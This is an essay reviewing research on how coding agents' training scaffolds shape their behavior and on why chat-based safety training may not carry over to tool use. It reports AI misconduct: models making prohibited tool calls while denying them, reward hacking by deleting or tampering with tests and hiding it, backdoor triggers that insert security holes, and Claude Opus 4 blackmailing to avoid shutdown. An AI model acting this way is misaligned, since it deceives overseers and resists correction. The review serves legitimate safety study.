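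The position paper *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that networks can give matching outputs on their training data but compute them in essentially different ways, and so generalize differently. It concludes that standard tests cannot assure the safety of widely used, general-purpose systems, and that researchers need to understand how structure in the data becomes structure in the network. A defender of the reduction argument can endorse this conclusion, since it describes work for the science of models, but it also means that this work is unfinished.

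Something like the second model does occur. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that models refused certain prompts in text-only chat but committed substantially more violations on the same prompts once they had working tools. Sometimes a model refused and made the prohibited tool call in the same output, like the bank assistant that denied what it had just done. One possible cause is a gap in the training data. Another is that tools give a model more ways to do harm.

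### Training inside the scaffold

The most direct answer to the objection is to train on agent runs, which puts the agent's contexts in the training data. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes this in unusual detail. Cursor, which sells a coding tool, started with Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion parameters, and trained it further on code. It then used reinforcement learning, which makes outputs from high-scoring runs more likely. The runs used the same harness that customers use, and the tools relied on a separate copy of Cursor's production servers.

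This training also covers compaction. Cursor applies the final reward to the model's summaries as well as its actions, so training favors summaries that led to good code and discourages those that lost important details. In Cursor's experiments, this method produced fewer errors and used far fewer tokens than a separate summarizing prompt.

The runs come from recent versions of the model, so the contexts change as the model does, as they do in DAgger. New weights can arrive in the middle of a training run. Cursor deliberately keeps some differences from ordinary use. In training, it sometimes checks tool arguments more strictly or removes certain tools, and it controls what the environments can reach on the internet. Training also produced unwanted habits, such as leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, and Cursor added rewards to correct them.

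*Train What You Deploy* (2026) points out that research training loops tend to leave out the memory, compaction, permission checks and sub-agents of commercial coding agents. Its method instead connects a production agent to the training program without modifying the agent.

Composer 2 scored 61.3% on Cursor's internal benchmark, compared with 36.0% for Kimi K2.5. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public set of software bugs, Composer 2 scored 73.7% and Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1%, both in Cursor's harness. But Kimi K2.5's developers reported 73.0% with their own setup, so much of the gain on that benchmark may come from learning to work in Cursor's harness, although the setups could differ in other ways. On Terminal-Bench, Composer 2 beat both of Kimi K2.5's scores by more than ten points, which is harder to explain by familiarity with a harness.

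### When the scaffold changes

What a model learns in one scaffold may not transfer to another. In *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, Mu, Shen and Shu (2026) trained a two-billion-parameter model to carry out small tasks on web pages. At each step, the model received a list of labeled fields, such as the instruction, the state of the page and the available actions. They then reversed the order of the fields without changing their contents. The best action in every situation stayed the same, but the model's preferred action changed in 52% of situations and its success rate fell from 85.0% to 19.2%. Displaying the action menu as a list made almost no difference.

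Mu and colleagues divide an agent's score $J$ into two parts:

$$J = C - M.$$

The score rewards success and penalizes departures from the untrained model's choices. The ceiling $C$ is the best score any policy could reach with that harness, and the mismatch $M$ is what this model loses by choosing worse actions. Reversing the fields left $C$ at 0.438 but raised $M$ from 0.015 to 0.484, so the model's score, $J = C - M$, fell from 0.423 to −0.046.

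The formula complicates comparisons of scaffolds around a fixed model. Mu and colleagues added an action that performs two clicks at once. This raised the ceiling slightly, but success dropped because the model hadn't trained with the action. After further training with the new harness, the model did better than it did after the same amount of further training with the old one. A developer who tested both harnesses only on the original model would have rejected the one that worked better after training.

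A small model trained on three families of web tasks is probably more brittle than a large one trained on many kinds of data. In *Learning What vs. Learning How*, Lee, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) offer a more general explanation by separating knowing how to solve a task from knowing how to operate an interface. They trained a four-billion-parameter model in two ways and tested it on tasks that require a series of function calls. One set of training examples showed solutions in other harnesses. The other used the test harness but spelled out every step, such as listing a folder and then creating a file named after the first entry, so the model learned the interface without having to work out a solution.

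| Training examples | Success in the test harness |
|---|---|
| Solutions from other harnesses | 8.5% |
| Spelled-out steps in the test harness | 32.5% |
| Both | 58.8% |

So the model could use what it had learned elsewhere, but only once it could operate the harness. Training the model to copy successful runs from a single harness sometimes reduced its performance in another to near zero, whereas reinforcement learning in a single harness did not substantially reduce performance in others.

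Other studies find partial transfer or none. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) trained a model in one harness, ZeroClaw, where its score rose by 13.5 points. Its score rose by only 3.3 and 4.6 points in two harnesses it had not trained with. The model started much lower in those two harnesses, so its relative gains were closer, at 42% in ZeroClaw and 29% and 38% in the others.

Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, trained an eight-billion-parameter model on recorded runs from four harnesses. Two versions of the method raised its success rate in those harnesses by an average of 0.48 and 0.77 percentage points, while the average difference between the best and worst of the four was 7.13 points. Neither version produced a significant gain in a fifth harness. These results provide little evidence about whether gains transfer to other harnesses, because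 the model barely improved in the four it was trained on. It also solved only about 6% of the tasks.

Developers have responded by varying the scaffold during training. KwaiKAT's *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) identifies overfitting to a fixed harness as a problem. The team randomly changes tool names, argument formats and prompts without changing what the tools do, and adds failures such as missing software and truncated output. Le and colleagues report that the developers of Kimi K3 also varied its harness in training. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that this variation improves performance in harnesses not used in training, but that the benefit depends on how developers choose the variants.

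Others accept the dependence and deploy the model with the scaffold it trained in. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) adapts a coding agent's tools and automatic checks while the model trains. Removing those additions after training, without changing the model's weights, lowered the success rate by up to 7.7 points.

None of this contradicts the reduction argument, which concerns a model whose weights are already fixed. But a researcher who wants to explain why the model responds as it does may have to study the scaffold it was trained in.

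### The same machinery in new contexts

Another answer to the objection is that researchers can study a model's mechanisms instead of its responses to particular inputs. The online discussion *Is there a ML agent that abandons it's utility function out-of-distribution* quotes a passage from *Techniques for optimizing worst-case performance* in which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues for part of this. He argues that gradient descent adjusts weights based only on their effect on the training data, so if part of a model is almost never active on that data, training cannot have made that part intelligent. A harmful failure that requires intelligence must therefore use parts of the model that were also active in training, under different conditions.

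Knowledge of a model's mechanisms could extend beyond the inputs anyone has tested. For example, a coding agent might delete a failing test and then write a report that hides the deletion. To do this well, the model has to predict what a reviewer will check. It would have developed that ability on ordinary work, where researchers can look for it and learn how it operates. They might then recognize it in a context that no tester had thought of.

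The argument is easy to overstate. The person who started the discussion conjectured from it that a model too far from its training data to behave well will also be too far to act intelligently. One reply firmly rejects this, arguing that the same machinery can keep working in a new situation without serving the same goal, as a soldier who defects keeps his fighting skills. Another reply adds that the abstractions behind a model's good behavior may break down sooner than those behind its abilities.

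Christiano's argument is weakest for behavior that only rare inputs trigger. For example, a model might write sound code unless the context contains a certain company's name, and then add a security hole. The model would use its understanding of security holes throughout training, because it often has to fix them. But the trigger could be a simple check for one string, which needs no intelligence and might never affect an output in training. According to one of the replies, there is very little hope of finding an arbitrary backdoor of this kind without an example of the trigger. The second model in the refusal example has a similar flaw, because the presence of tools never affected what it did in training.

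The discussion also covers a safeguard that stops the system when an input is too unlike the training data. Developers can train a program to compress and reconstruct the training data, then measure how badly it reconstructs each new input. If a factory robot opened an emergency exit by mistake and received images of the sky, the program would reconstruct them badly and the robot would shut down. However, a new machine on the factory floor might look familiar enough to pass but require different behavior. For a language model agent, where nearly every long context is new, the safeguard's success would depend on which differences the program ignored.

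A researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes a more ambitious plan. ARC hopes to monitor training, detect structure as it forms in the model, and use that structure to estimate the model's behavior by calculation. The calculation also needs a description of the relevant inputs. For an agent, that description would have to come from the scaffold and the environment, so even a complete account of the model's mechanisms would not remove the need to study the induced context distribution.

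### A character that carries over

Distance from the training data would matter less if training gave the model a stable character. In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah propose that it does. On their account, a model learns to simulate many characters while training to predict human text. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely explain the model's behavior in use.

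The theory predicts how the effects of training spread. Training on an input $x$ with output $y$ should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would answer $x$ with $y$. For example, models trained to write insecure code for simple programming tasks have gone on to express a desire to harm people, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The effect disappears if the prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. Under the theory, this is because a helpful character would write insecure code on request, while a malicious one would insert it covertly.

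Evidence also comes from inside the network. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified a "toxic persona" feature, a pattern of internal activity in GPT-4o. According to Marks and colleagues, strengthening or weakening this feature changes how much misaligned behavior the model produces, and the feature is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in the original training text. It was more active in a version of GPT-4o trained on examples of reward hacking than in a comparison model, though both scored 0% on the study's main test of misalignment. The internal measurement therefore detected a change that the behavioral test missed. Such measurements may help anticipate an agent's behavior, but this result does not establish that the model would have done harm as an agent.

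Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behavior the Assistant explains. In one experiment, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in the user's voice that said a coin flip would decide between a probability problem and a program for poisoning a city's water. The model then continued the message from the point where the coin landed. It chose the harmless outcome 88% of the time and the harmful one 1% of the time, whereas the model before post-training usually gave the two outcomes about even odds in tests of this kind. Marks and colleagues don't think the experiment settles whether the Assistant's preferences influenced text by another character or the network has preferences apart from any character.

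They also expect that much more post-training could teach a model to pursue goals that don't belong to any character. Post-training grew substantially during 2025, but they saw no sign of the theory becoming less useful that year.

The character a model adopts can also depend on the context. Marks and colleagues cite evidence that emotional conversations can move a model away from the Assistant character. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that Claude Sonnet 4 was more likely to sabotage research in a fictional scenario when the AI in it had a name other than Claude. Developers often name an agent in the scaffold's system prompt, so their choice of name could affect which character the model adopts.

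### Safety training on chats

A stable character should behave as well with tools as in conversation, but safety training on chats has not always achieved this. Gringras reports that MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) showed that training on human feedback did not prevent emergent misalignment when models moved from chats to agent tasks. Gringras also cites that study as linking reward hacking with emergent misalignment.

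Kutasov and colleagues describe a similar gap in Anthropic's own products. When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, nearly all of its safety data consisted of chats without tools. The researchers tested models in fictional dilemmas, including one in which an agent is about to be shut down and has evidence that the person responsible is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same research. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the main cause was the gap in coverage rather than training that had accidentally rewarded the behavior. They suggest that where safety training gave too little guidance, the model fell back on what it had learned from stories about AI.

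The next experiments compared ways of closing the gap. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 did something unethical in three dilemmas involving blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Additional training data | Amount | Unethical runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also discusses its values | 30 million tokens | About 3% |
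| More of the same, with discussion of values | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Chats advising users on the users' own dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The chats in the last row contained no tool use, and the dilemmas were the user's rather than the AI's. Yet training on them worked as well as training on the largest set of examples resembling the test, with about a twenty-eighth of the data. The result depended on a final step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's written principles; without it, the rate was 19%.

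Data unlike the agent's contexts changed its behavior more efficiently than data that closely resembled them, which is a problem for a simple version of the objection. Similar contexts were also not enough, since 30 million tokens of good behavior in nearly the same dilemmas had only a modest effect. What the responses taught mattered more than how closely the inputs matched. The persona selection model can explain this, because advice with carefully argued reasons gives more information about a character than a correct action does. Fictional stories about admirable AIs also helped, as the theory would predict. In one experiment, large sets of them, combined with documents about Anthropic's principles, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%.

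Another experiment resembled the example of the two models that agree in every chat. To tell those models apart, a developer would need harmful requests with tools in the context. Kutasov and colleagues added tool definitions and more varied system prompts to some safety exercises built around harmful requests in chats. The requests stayed the same, and the tools were of no use for them. Even so, behavior in the agent dilemmas improved slightly but significantly faster during training.

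A defender of the reduction argument can reasonably count these results as a success for the science of models, because the researchers traced a failure of agents to a feature of the training data and largely fixed it by changing the data. But the researchers needed tests with tools to discover the failure and learn which chats would help. They also say they don't fully understand why several of the methods work.

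The tests cover only a few situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on dilemmas much like those in the test and almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the original test, but Anthropic has published examples of Claude taking unintended actions during evaluations and internal use.

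Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack in training environments that encourage it. Training on agent runs can make unfamiliar contexts familiar to the model, but it can also teach the model to reward hack. KwaiKAT found that some runs passed their tests by hard-coding answers or tampering with the tests, and it removes such runs or gives them less weight. A developer who rewarded every passing run would teach the model to cheat in the contexts that the training was meant to cover.
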